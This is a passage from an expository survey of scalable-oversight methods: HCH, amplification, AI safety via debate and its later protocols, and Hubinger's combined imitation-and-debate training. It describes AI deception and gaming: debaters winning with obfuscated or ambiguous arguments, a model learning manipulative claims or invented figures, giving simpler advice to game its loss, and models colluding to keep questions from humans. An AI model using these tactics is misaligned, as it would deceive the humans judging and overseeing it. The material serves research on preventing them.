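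Wei Dai argued that it is unclear how a low-bandwidth HCH could do complex tasks without running the arbitrary programs that Hubinger wants to forbid. Hubinger replied that this objection concerned HCH's competitiveness (its ability to do the work people want from advanced AI), not its alignment. He also favours high bandwidth because he doubts that low-bandwidth overseers can do very much. Wei Dai answered that alignment is trivial if competitiveness doesn't matter, since trainers could tell every human to refuse anything beyond simple arithmetic. Hubinger called this a good point and restated his claim, saying that real humans with careful instructions would form an HCH "more likely to be uncompetitive than it is to be unaligned".

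This is a substantial concession, because developers with a hard problem may turn to a less safe system that can solve it. Hubinger thinks HCH will be capable enough if people can always split the tasks they can't solve into easier ones. It will fall short if some tasks need flashes of insight that a tree of humans cannot reproduce. When Christiano first described HCH in 2016, he guessed that an approval-maximising version could probably be as capable as the learning algorithm behind it, but an imitative version probably could not.

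### Adding some reward to imitation

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, Christiano had earlier looked for a way to make imitation work for a limited learner. In his approach, the human adapts the demonstration to what the AI system can do. Both attempt a task, and a second AI system guesses which of them made each attempt. The first system tries to pass for the human. The human has to do the task properly but otherwise tries to pass for the system. In the block example, the human would slow down to 10 seconds, which the robot could copy.

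The game doesn't reward either player for effects on the outside world, so the system has little reason to engineer them. But the game can teach only what both players can do in the same way. If the human can only walk and the robot can only crawl, the game will not teach the robot to move at all, even though each can move on its own. Wei Dai proposed a similar approach for amplification, in which Amp(M) would simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, and try another approach whenever M stopped learning. Christiano had not replied when Wei Dai reported the suggestion.

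Trainers can also keep the original demonstrations and add a reward that ranks imperfect copies. The robot would learn from the human how to grip and place the blocks, while a reward for a standing pile would rank a slow success above a close imitation that fails. Saunders is most optimistic about such mixtures. A model can learn faster from imitation when the human's answers are good, and faster from reward when they are poor or hard to reproduce. Christiano suggests making the reward harder to game by penalising M for drifting too far from what an imitator would do, though he calls such solutions tricky.

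Hubinger wanted the benefits of reward while keeping HCH as the optimum. His proposal in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020) bases the reward on debates and lets trainers reduce its weight to zero during training, leaving only imitation. This works well if M can match Amp(M) by the time the weight reaches zero. If it still can't, removing the reward brings back the problem of the robot that imitates best by always failing, while keeping it continues to reward M for pleasing whoever judges the debates.

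## What can a judge learn from a debate about an answer too complex to check?

A reward for winning debates improves M only if honest debaters tend to win. In 2018, Irving and colleagues argued that they would, even when the judge could not check the whole answer. Later work has found conditions under which this can be proved, but also a type of dishonest argument that can win the original game.

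### One path through the argument

Debate is a zero-sum game between two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are usually copies of the same model. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the winner, perhaps instructed to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing".

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them resigns, having nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge shouldn't stop the debate as soon as they feel sure, because they might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's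 first statement and of Alaska after Alice's reply.

Most of the relevant facts never come up in a debate. Neither debater mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers, and if Alice switched to Hawaii she would lose, since Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. The possible statements and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. That path is still evidence about the rest of the tree, because a debater who had a better reply would have used it. Similarly, an amateur can get a good idea of which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game.

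This reasoning requires debaters who are skilled and roughly equal. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell a lie that he can't refute, which is one reason to use copies of the same model. Since neither debater is assigned to lie, both may give the same answer, and the hope is that training leads them both to the true one. After training, M can state its opening answer without a debate.

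When a question is too hard to settle within the limit, the judge should reward a debater who admits that the answer is unclear and successfully defends that claim. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to show an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. The judge's instructions need some care, since debate would be useless if a debater could always win by claiming that the answer is unclear.

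### From NP to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues made the idea precise by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. The number of steps such a program takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. The questions it can settle depend on the arguments it receives.

| What the judge hears | When the answer is "yes" | Class of questions |
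|---|---|---|
| Only the question | The judge works out that it is | P |
| One statement | Some statement convinces the judge | NP |
| A statement and a reply | Some statement convinces the judge, whatever the reply | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number of statements | The first debater can win against any replies | PSPACE |

NP contains the questions whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. For example, finding a school timetable without clashes can take a long search, but a finished one is quick to check. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One example is finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves. For every question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debate produces the right answer.

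For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob asks her to split the total, and she says four lie between 1 and 8 and three between 9 and 16. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice says one prime is in 9 to 12 and two are in 13 to 16. Bob challenges the count for 13 to 16, and she puts one in 13 to 14 and one in 15 to 16. When Bob challenges the count for 15 to 16, she has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins.

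The judge did a little addition and tested one number out of sixteen. For all numbers of up to 100 digits, the same debate would take about 332 halvings and still end with a single test, although no computer could check the numbers one by one. Lying more cleverly doesn't help Alice, because if her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too.

The result is only an analogy for debates between real models, because it assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob could win the debate about primes because he knew, at every step, which of Alice's two counts was false.

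People may also find a debate hard to follow. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof that is thousands of pages long and full of concepts the judge has never met. One debater has to name the first mistake, and the debate narrows until the two sides disagree only about whether one statement follows from a few others. A judge with some training in logic might be able to decide that without understanding the terms, but a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. Experiments are needed to find out how well real judges do.

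### What a debater can find that amplification misses

In theory, amplification can also solve any problem in PSPACE. One definition of this class uses games of polynomial length, which resemble debate, and another uses recursion of polynomial depth, which resembles amplification's tree of subquestions. The practical differences between the two methods come from who chooses the subquestions. In amplification, H chooses them and copies of M answer, while in debate, Bob chooses which of Alice's claims to examine.

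This can make debates much shorter. Suppose the question is which of 1,024 holiday destinations is best, and the judge can compare any two. Alice names one, Bob names a better one if it exists, and the judge compares them. An amplified human who compares two places at a time has to ask for the best of each half of the list, and each of those questions splits again, which gives a tree ten levels deep. Irving later described this in a comment as constant depth for debate against logarithmic depth for amplification. Depth matters because small errors in M's replies can build up from level to level. Debate doesn't have this advantage on every question. To dispute an average over a large set of numbers, the debaters have to keep halving the set, as they did with the primes.

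In the discussion below Irving's comment, Christiano tells Wei Dai that he sees debate's main advantage as the debater's ability to steer towards an error so deep in an amplification tree that training may never visit it. If every question splits into ten subquestions and the tree has six levels, there are a million questions at the bottom. Training that visits 1,000 of them at random has about a 0.1% chance of reaching one particular error, while a debater who knows where it is can reach it in six moves. Training the questioner in amplification as an adversary would give it the same ability, but would also make amplification much more like debate.

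### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Steering works only if the debater knows where the error is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems. The researchers found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. In one, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later, once it was clear which meaning would help. If the debaters were models, the other side could question a saved copy of that debater, which would not have seen the rest of the debate and so could not tell which meaning would help.

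They could not stop what they call an obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many steps that neither the opponent nor the judge can find its flaw. Their example is a very large number N, the product of two primes. A quick test shows that N is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and neither debater can find them.

Alice claims that N is prime anyway. She argues that N has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, and she picks X so that Bob cannot tell which half of her argument is wrong. Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one half is wrong. If he could reliably tell which, he could use the same method to factor N. He has to guess which half to challenge, and Alice then splits that range in the same way. As this repeats, the debate almost certainly ends on a range that contains no factors, and the judge checks it and finds that Alice is right about that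 range.

Alice can raise the same objection to Bob's proof that the test works, saying that one of its steps must be wrong, although she doesn't know which. In both cases, the judge hears a long argument, hears the opponent insist that it contains a flaw somewhere, and examines a step that turns out to be correct.

Barnes and Christiano do not think debate would fail on this example, since Bob might convince the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of N. They are more worried about the physics debates, where they found no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments. They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". If A is false, only the first assertion is false, and if A is true, only the second is. Alice can defend each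 assertion in the same way, using a new statement every time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false, so a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

This undermines the hope that debaters could explore small parts of an argument too large for anyone to write out. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust two kinds of argument, those short enough that the debaters could find a single flaw by going through them and those so robust that only a large number of flaws would make the conclusion false. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An expert may be justifiably confident because of long experience with similar problems but unable to lay out the reasons in steps a layperson could check.

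Amplification has the same problem when a decomposition includes questions beyond M's ability, according to the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post. An amplified human might ask M whether N has a factor in each of 1,000 ranges. M could output "no" every time and be right for at least 998 of them. H would conclude from these answers that N is prime, and M would learn to repeat that conclusion. H can't always tell such a decomposition from a good one without expanding the whole tree of questions.

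### Writing the argument out in full

The first repair keeps to arguments that the debaters can write out completely. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which appeared at a conference the following year, use a simple protocol:

1. Alice writes down every step of her reasoning, in steps that a human could judge.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
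3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) illustrates this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice's instructions are to search the literature, discard studies with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and then combine the results statistically. In her transcript, she predicts for every study whether a human expert would find a clear flaw in it. Bob reviews these predictions and disputes one, and the expert reads only that study.

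Obfuscation fails here because Bob can examine every step himself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. The method also allows for judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question. Alice then states the probability that a human would say yes, and Bob can challenge it.

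Explaining every shortcut makes the transcript much longer. Suppose M can solve a problem in 1,000 steps using shortcuts it has learned, and each shortcut takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a human. A full transcript would have a million steps. If Alice explained only the shortcut that Bob challenged, she would need about 2,000. But this brings back the original problem, because Bob may not know which shortcut gave a wrong result.

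*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question that her argument relies on. For N, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Bob knows the answer, so he can catch her bluffing. But for some problems, producing a realistic question with a known answer is too hard, so this test doesn't work in general.

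### Rewarding Bob for honest uncertainty

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to arguments that nobody writes out in full, but change the debaters' roles. Alice still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob now estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick one and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. She earns a reward in proportion to his error, but only if she gets the direction right. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

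If Alice offers ten subclaims and neither she nor Bob knows which one is false, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't exploit these estimates, because she would need to know which subclaim is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, on average over the training questions, using not much more computing power than she does.

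Honest debaters pay for this protection. Bob can also express doubt about every part of a true argument, and if small doubts about the parts add up to a large doubt about the whole, Alice will lose even though she is right. She therefore needs a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if, for every ε, the following holds:

if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, then the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε

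A small ρ means the conclusion can survive some errors. When a conclusion requires all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to a 10% risk. Instability makes the method less useful, because the protocol rejects a true answer if Alice has no stable argument for it, but it doesn't lead the protocol to accept false answers.

The guarantee has other limits. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's and may be complicated, so the proof has Alice choose her strategy first and Bob respond to it. The bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. For ten subclaims, this factor is more than a billion, so the theorem is useful only if Alice splits her claims into a few parts at a time. In the paper's first version, the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers who then joined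 the project found and corrected it, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

### Checking a subclaim at random

Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in October 2026 in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice again splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. After the last round, a human checks the one remaining subclaim.

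Their main example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Say there are 99 papers, and Alice names 66 of them, two thirds, that she says are sound and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of picking a false one, slightly more than 1 in 4.

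If Alice had said that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single false statement could have changed the result, and Bob's chance of finding it would have been as low as 1 in 50. The protocol lets Bob reject such an argument as too sensitive.

Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, which equals the stability ρ in prover-estimator debate. Bob gives every subclaim a weight, so that any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight of all the subclaims that meets this condition is ρ. In the example, he gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. He then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, his chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ.

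A false subclaim also needs a false argument to support it, so the same reasoning applies at the next level. If the debate is d levels deep, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, while the complete tree has qᵈ claims at the bottom. With q = 99 subclaims at every step and d = 3, that is 99³ = 970,299 claims.

| What the conclusion requires | Bob's chance at each level, at least | Average number of debates needed to catch a lie at depth 3, at most |
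|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99, where Alice claims 66 | 1 in 4 | 4³ = 64 |
| A majority of 99, where Alice claims 50 | 1 in 50 | 50³ = 125,000 |
| All 99 | 1 in 99 | 99³ = 970,299 |

In the first case, 300 debates would catch a false answer with a probability of about 99%, and each debate needs at most one human judgement. M does much more work, because Alice has to answer 99 subquestions at each of the three levels. Over 300 debates, that is up to 89,100 answers, so debate saves much less computation than human time.

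The last row shows that random checks are no better than going through the complete tree when an argument depends on every step being correct. A mathematical proof is valid only if all its steps are, and Alice's argument that N is prime requires every one of her ranges to be free of factors. The protocol limits Alice to arguments in which a lie would require many false subclaims, so that Bob can find one by chance, but it doesn't make obfuscated arguments easier to see through.

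Within these limits, the guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It applies to each question rather than to an average, and honest play is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. An honest Alice always wins if she can split her claim at every level while keeping the sensitivity at or below the limit, and can correctly answer every resulting subquestion.

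They also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step of a tree of depth d, and all the questions at the bottom are different, then any checker who is right with probability 1 − δ (with δ below one half) under every possible set of human judgements needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ of those judgements. For a sensitivity of 4, a depth of 3 and an accuracy of 99%, that is at least 63 judgements. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and the checker can see the whole tree. It also counts the judgements that Bob predicts for himself, so it doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge checks a single step but Bob has to go through all of them.

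### How much work does the opponent do?

Bob's role is much smaller than it was in 2018, when he had to know which of Alice's claims was false and steer the debate towards it. In the October 2026 protocol, he solves a small optimisation problem and picks at random, so most of the protection that was supposed to come from his insight now comes from robustness.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the opponent. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that both conditions may fail in practice. They show how a single untrusted AI can prove to a much weaker checker that it has carried out a long computation correctly, provided the result would not change if a small fraction of the human judgements in it were wrong. If the computation can tolerate errors in 5% of these judgements, the checker needs on the order of 20 human judgements.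 They note that tasks can often be made more robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

Their method can't fully replace debate, because it requires an exact description of the whole computation in advance, whereas in a debate Alice can work out her decomposition as she goes. It also can't handle fragile computations, where the result depends on every human judgement being right, because the checker would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-AI method of this type works for every computation.

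All these results treat human judgement as a black box: the models can query or predict what a person would say but cannot inspect how the person decides. Older theorems about checking computations avoid such limits by using the exact code of the program being checked. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do the same with a human mind, though a weaker assumption about human judgement might still allow better protocols.

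The theorems also count whatever the human says at the bottom of the tree as correct, so at best a debate finds the answer that H would reach by judging every part of the argument. If H is consistently biased about which studies are sound, for example, the debate will reproduce that bias. HCH has the same problem because it also relies on very many human judgements adding up to a good answer.

It is also unclear how many real questions have stable arguments. Li and colleagues call the stability requirement natural, because one should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on fuzzy human judgement and would no longer hold if a single piece of evidence were wrong. That reasoning is persuasive for a review of 99 papers, but less so for a safety check on a complicated plan, where the plan is safe only if every part is and one overlooked fault can cause a disaster.

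### Can the debaters learn to play well?

The theorems describe good strategies but don't show that training will find them. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argued in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) that this leaves out an essential part of the problem, because debate is meant to be a training method. They think advanced AI will probably surpass people less through raw computing power than by learning facts about the world that people haven't.

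In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters face a series of questions without knowing how the judge decides, only that the judge belongs to a known set of possible judges. After each debate they hear the verdict but never the correct answer, and the researchers count how often the proposed answer is wrong. They construct cases in which debaters who try to beat each other never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate to find out how the judge decides make only a fixed number of mistakes. Adversarial debate may therefore be a poor way for debaters to learn what counts as a good argument, even if it settles questions well once both sides know.

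Each wrong verdict can lead a model to make several mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, some methods have an error rate that settles at roughly the rate of wrong labels, provided the problem is learnable at all. For debate, Lechner and colleagues show that for every constant d above 1 there are problems where the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes if all verdicts are correct, but where k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. With d = 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could lead to something like a thousand wrong answers. These problems are specially constructed worst cases, and wrong verdicts may do less damage on real questions, but they show that a model may be unreliable even when its judge is right nearly all the time.

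## How can imitation and debate outcomes train the same model?

A model trained only on debate verdicts has nothing else to correct it when a verdict is wrong. Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate* gives the model, M, a second training signal by changing who debates. Hubinger has amplified humans, who can each consult M while writing, argue with each other, whereas Irving and colleagues had copies of M argue in front of a person. The outcome of the debate still provides a reward, and M can also learn to imitate the amplified humans' arguments.

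### One training step

For each question, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The system draws a question Q from the training questions.
2. An amplified human writes the first argument, which includes a proposed answer to Q.
3. An amplified human decides whether this argument is a sufficient answer to Q, given everything in the debate so far.
4. If it isn't, the other side writes the next argument, and step 3 repeats. One side writes arguments 0, 2, 4 and so on, and the other writes arguments 1, 3, 5 and so on.
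5. Once an argument is sufficient, an amplified human decides whether the even or the odd arguments were more helpful in answering Q.
6. Training adjusts M using the debate reward (+1 for the winning side and −1 for the losing side), the imitation loss, and a penalty for behaviour that an amplified human considers potentially catastrophic.

The same model M advises both sides of the debate, the person who decides when to stop, and the judge. The system also stores a trace of how each argument came about. Debaters can examine this trace with transparency tools, which show what happens inside a model, and tell the judge if they find signs of deception.

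People write the debate arguments, so the reward for winning reaches M through the advice it gives them. In the survey of 11 proposals, Hubinger treats M's replies to the human as its actions and the score the human achieves with their help as the reward. If an argument wins, M becomes more likely to give the kind of advice that went into it. The imitation loss works more directly, by measuring how far M's own answer to a question is from the amplified human's answer.

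In simplified notation that differs from Hubinger's, the quantity that training reduces is

L(M) = λ × D − (1 − λ) × R + C

Here D is the imitation loss, R is the average debate reward, and C is the catastrophe penalty. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much imitation counts. R has a minus sign because training lowers L but should raise the reward.

### A debate about where to go on holiday

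Suppose someone who lives in the United States, has no passport, and leaves in five weeks asks whether to go to Alaska or Bali. They don't need a passport for Alaska. The details and numbers here are invented.

The human on the even side asks M which place will be warmer and what each would cost, then recommends Bali. The human deciding whether this is sufficient asks M what could prevent the trip and learns that the passport could, so the debate continues. The human on the odd side asks how long a passport takes, learns that it takes six weeks, and recommends Alaska. The debate continues again because there might be a faster service. The human on the even side asks M, learns that an express passport takes two weeks, and recommends Bali again. An amplified human accepts this argument as sufficient and names the even side the winner.

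M now does the same three writing tasks in training without a human. Distance runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for completely different ones.

| Argument | The amplified human's version | M's version | Distance | Debate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (even) | Bali, because it is warm and affordable | Bali, because it is warm | 0.2 | +1 |
| 1 (odd) | Alaska, because a passport takes six weeks | Alaska, because the scenery is beautiful | 0.6 | −1 |
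| 2 (even) | Bali, because an express passport takes two weeks | Bali, because an express passport takes nine days | 0.1 | +1 |

M has most to learn from the amplified human's argument 1, because it raises a point that M missed, the passport. The imitation loss makes M more likely to raise that point, even though the argument lost. But the debate reward makes M slightly less likely to say that a passport takes six weeks, because that true advice went into a losing argument.

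Losing a single debate doesn't show whether an argument was bad or was good but met a better reply. Averaging over many debates reduces this problem. If the passport objection wins six debates out of ten, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so M learns to raise it.

In argument 2, M's wording is very close to the amplified human's, but its figure for the express service's processing time is wrong. Suppose M can't reliably reproduce the right figure. It could still recommend Bali on condition that the traveller first checks the processing time. That would be better advice, but it is further from what the amplified human wrote, so imitation alone favours the made-up figure. The debate reward can favour the advice to check, because an opponent that can give the real processing time will often defeat the made-up figure.

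In a summary of the proposal for the Alignment Newsletter, Shah gives this as the reason for adding a reward. Shah had asked in the comments whether this was the purpose, or whether Hubinger wanted M to learn useful skills from a task well suited to reinforcement learning, such as a video game. Hubinger confirmed the first explanation.

### Choosing how to mix the signals

Hubinger lists three ways to combine the imitation loss with the debate reward. The simplest is the weighted sum above, whose result can depend heavily on λ. The next table compares three answers that M might give in argument 2, leaving out the catastrophe penalty. M wins 30% of debates with the made-up figure, 70% with the advice to check, and 100% with a manipulative argument, the false claim that every travel expert has already chosen Bali. These numbers are also invented.

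| M's answer | Distance | Average reward | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 0.6 | Loss at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bali, with a made-up processing time | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Bali, if the express service is fast enough | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Bali, because every expert has chosen it | 0.9 | +1.0 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

Training favours the answer with the lowest loss, which is the manipulative argument at λ = 0.5 and the made-up figure at λ = 0.8. M learns to give the useful answer only if λ is between about 0.55 and 0.73. Trainers couldn't work out this range in advance, because they wouldn't know how often each kind of answer wins, and the range would differ from question to question.

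Another option is constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises the reward while keeping the imitation loss below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, M would give the useful answer, because the manipulative one is too far from what an amplified human would write, however often it wins. With a limit of 0.2, only the made-up figure would be allowed. The limit prevents M from choosing an outlandish answer because its reward is large, but someone still has to choose the limit. In the survey, Hubinger considers limiting M's distance from HCH and notes that the result might not be outer aligned. That would depend on how trainers measure the distance and on whether small departures from HCH are harmless. Even a small change in wording can do harm, since a person told "two weeks" instead of "nine days", or the reverse, could miss their holiday.

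Hubinger's remaining option includes closeness to the amplified human's answer in the reward. M would then try an answer and receive one score that combines closeness with success in the debate. With the same weights, this would rank the three answers as the weighted sum does. But M would probably learn more slowly, because the score would measure only how good its own attempt was, whereas an ordinary imitation loss trains M directly on the words the amplified human used.

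### Two ways to move between debate and imitation

Trainers can change the mixture during training. If they gradually raise λ to 1, the debate reward fades out and M ends up learning by pure imitation, which leads towards HCH. If they lower λ to 0, M ends up learning from debate alone. Hubinger favours ending with imitation because he thinks the combined procedure would then be about as likely as imitative amplification to be outer aligned at optimum, while M would still have benefited from the debate reward earlier in training.

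However, the benefit has to last after the reward is removed. In the example, raising λ to 1 would make the made-up figure the best answer again, unless M had by then learned how long an express passport takes. According to the survey, training on the reward first will help only if doing well at the rewarded task is closely related to imitating HCH well. Hubinger suggests debate and text prediction as good candidates for such a task. Debate is a plausible candidate, since a debater who looks up processing times to win will also be better at predicting what an amplified human would write. But a debater who has learned to invent expert opinions will have to unlearn that habit.

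Changing the length of the debate can also adjust the balance. If an amplified human always accepts the first argument, there is no opponent to beat, and M can learn only by imitation. The longer debates run, the more the procedure resembles ordinary debate. Hubinger likes this because the procedure should adjust itself. If amplification works well, the first argument will be good enough to end the debate, and otherwise the other side will get a turn. Trainers could also bias the decision towards stopping after the first argument as training goes on, which is another route to HCH.

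This self-adjustment works only if the amplified human can recognise a poor answer. The most worrying errors in amplification are those that both the human and M overlook, and a human who overlooks an error will accept the answer before an opponent can attack it. If nobody had thought of passports, the holiday debate would have ended with the first recommendation of Bali, and M would have learned to copy it.

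The rule also goes against Irving and colleagues' advice not to stop a debate as soon as the judge feels sure. Stopping then favors the side that has just spoken and gives debaters a reason to sound conclusive. Trainers could reduce both problems by letting a random share of debates continue after someone has accepted an answer.

### Asking a human only when it helps

The holiday debate required three arguments, three decisions about whether to stop, and a verdict. If humans did all seven tasks, a million training questions with debates of this length would need seven million human answers. Hubinger therefore adds a random rule for choosing, each time, whether an amplified human or M alone answers. The amplified human could answer a fixed fraction of the time, such as one time in a hundred, which would reduce the total to 70,000 human answers. The human could also answer more often when M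 is uncertain. Since M will sometimes replace the judge, it has to learn to judge debates as well as take part in them.

Hubinger cites his earlier proposal, *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification), as an example of such a rule. It adds a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict how good M's answer to a question will be. A human splits a question into two subquestions, and the adversary predicts how well M would answer each. M answers the one it is expected to handle better, and the other goes back to a human, who may split it again. The human at the top combines the two answers or asks for two more. The adversary's choices are slightly random, so humans sometimes also see the subquestion M is expected to handle better.

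Suppose every question splits in two and the tree has ten levels. Humans would have to handle 1,023 questions to cover the whole tree, but only ten to follow a single path through it. If the adversary is good, that path leads to the part of the tree where M's answers most need correction. The adversary steers towards a flaw as a debater would, but by choosing questions instead of arguing. After training, people could also use the adversary to find mistakes in M's reasoning, expanding the tree behind an answer only where the adversary predicts an error.

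As M improves, it can replace humans in the remaining steps. Once the adversary's confidence in M's answer to a question passes a set threshold, M answers instead of the human. For extra practice, M also splits questions itself, answers the parts, and trains on the combined answers, with no human involved.

Shah suggested a simpler version in which the system would toss a biased coin for each subquestion, with the bias depending on the adversary's prediction. A human might then receive both subquestions, one or neither. Hubinger at first objected that M's extra practice allowed more training without more human work, but then agreed that the simpler version could achieve the same thing when the adversary was satisfied with both of M's answers.

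Hubinger acknowledges that saving human work in this way introduces new risks. If M is much stronger than the adversary, the adversary may miss M's errors. Letting each model consult the other might keep them more evenly matched. If the two models had goals of their own, they might cooperate to keep a particular question from ever reaching a human. The adversary may also be unable to find some errors, just as it may be unable to find the factors of a very large number. Hubinger left these last two problems open and said explicitly that he was not presenting the proposal as a way to build an aligned system.

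The combined procedure also keeps a second copy of M, called the target network, which it updates regularly but holds fixed between updates. This copy can help the amplified human produce the answers that M learns to imitate. Using it keeps those answers steady, as the running average of M did in the 2018 experiment.

Hubinger notes in the survey that a model could reduce its imitation loss by giving the human simpler and less useful advice, because that would make the human's answer easier to predict. In the holiday example, M could stop mentioning passports, and the amplified human's arguments would become as simple as M's own. Using a fixed copy to give the advice also prevents this until the next update, because changes to M can't affect the current answers. Simpler advice could still reduce the loss after that update, but only a model that looks beyond its current answer would have a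 reason to give it.

### Do the arguments for debate still apply?

The argument for debate depends on its equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only their own. If honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium, and self-play leads the debaters there, training should make them honest. Shah objected that the combined procedure did not seem to ensure that training would reach this equilibrium, so it was unclear why the procedure should keep the benefits of debate.

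Hubinger replied that the game itself was unchanged. It is still zero-sum, and M still learns from the reward by playing against itself. Shah answered that humans help write the arguments and don't behave as if the game were zero-sum. Shah used rock-paper-scissors to illustrate how M's best strategy could be very different when its words reach the game only through a human.

In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose M advises a human who dislikes paper. A third of the time that M recommends paper, the human plays rock instead, but otherwise they follow M's advice. If M recommends the three moves equally often, the human will play rock 44% of the time, scissors 33% and paper 22%. An opponent who always plays paper will then win 44% of the games and lose 33%.

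M can correct for this by recommending paper more often.

| Move | M recommends | The human plays |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 50% | 50% × ⅔ = 33% |
| Scissors | 33% | 33% |
| Rock | 17% | 17% + 50% × ⅓ = 33% |

M's best advice therefore differs from the best way to play. In a debate, M might learn to exaggerate a point because the human tends to understate it. The argument that reaches the judge could still be fair, but M's own answer would be exaggerated, and people will rely on that answer after training.

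In the same example, the reward also conflicts with imitation. The reward trains M to recommend paper half the time, while the imitation loss trains it to copy the human, who plays paper a third of the time. If M did copy the human, it would recommend paper less often, and the human would then play it even less. With imitation alone, the share of paper would fall by a third in every round, from one third to about 4% after five rounds. M and the amplified human would agree exactly only when neither played paper, and an opponent who always played paper would then win two games out of three.

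Shah offered two possible defences. The first is that any human reliable enough for amplification or debate may not distort M's advice in this way, since an amplified human should be more capable than M alone. The second is that M may only need to help the human produce true and useful arguments, although this could conflict with training M to imitate those arguments.

Hubinger said this was basically his view. He mostly wanted the procedure to end in imitation, so he was not very worried if the debate equilibrium shifted somewhat. If trainers wanted to end with debate, he expected M and the amplified human to become nearly identical in most cases, which would restore the usual equilibrium. The rock-paper-scissors player is an exception, because M and the human can agree only on a losing strategy. The defence therefore depends on humans passing on M's advice without a consistent bias. This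 is more important when training ends with imitation, because each round copies the previous round's bias.

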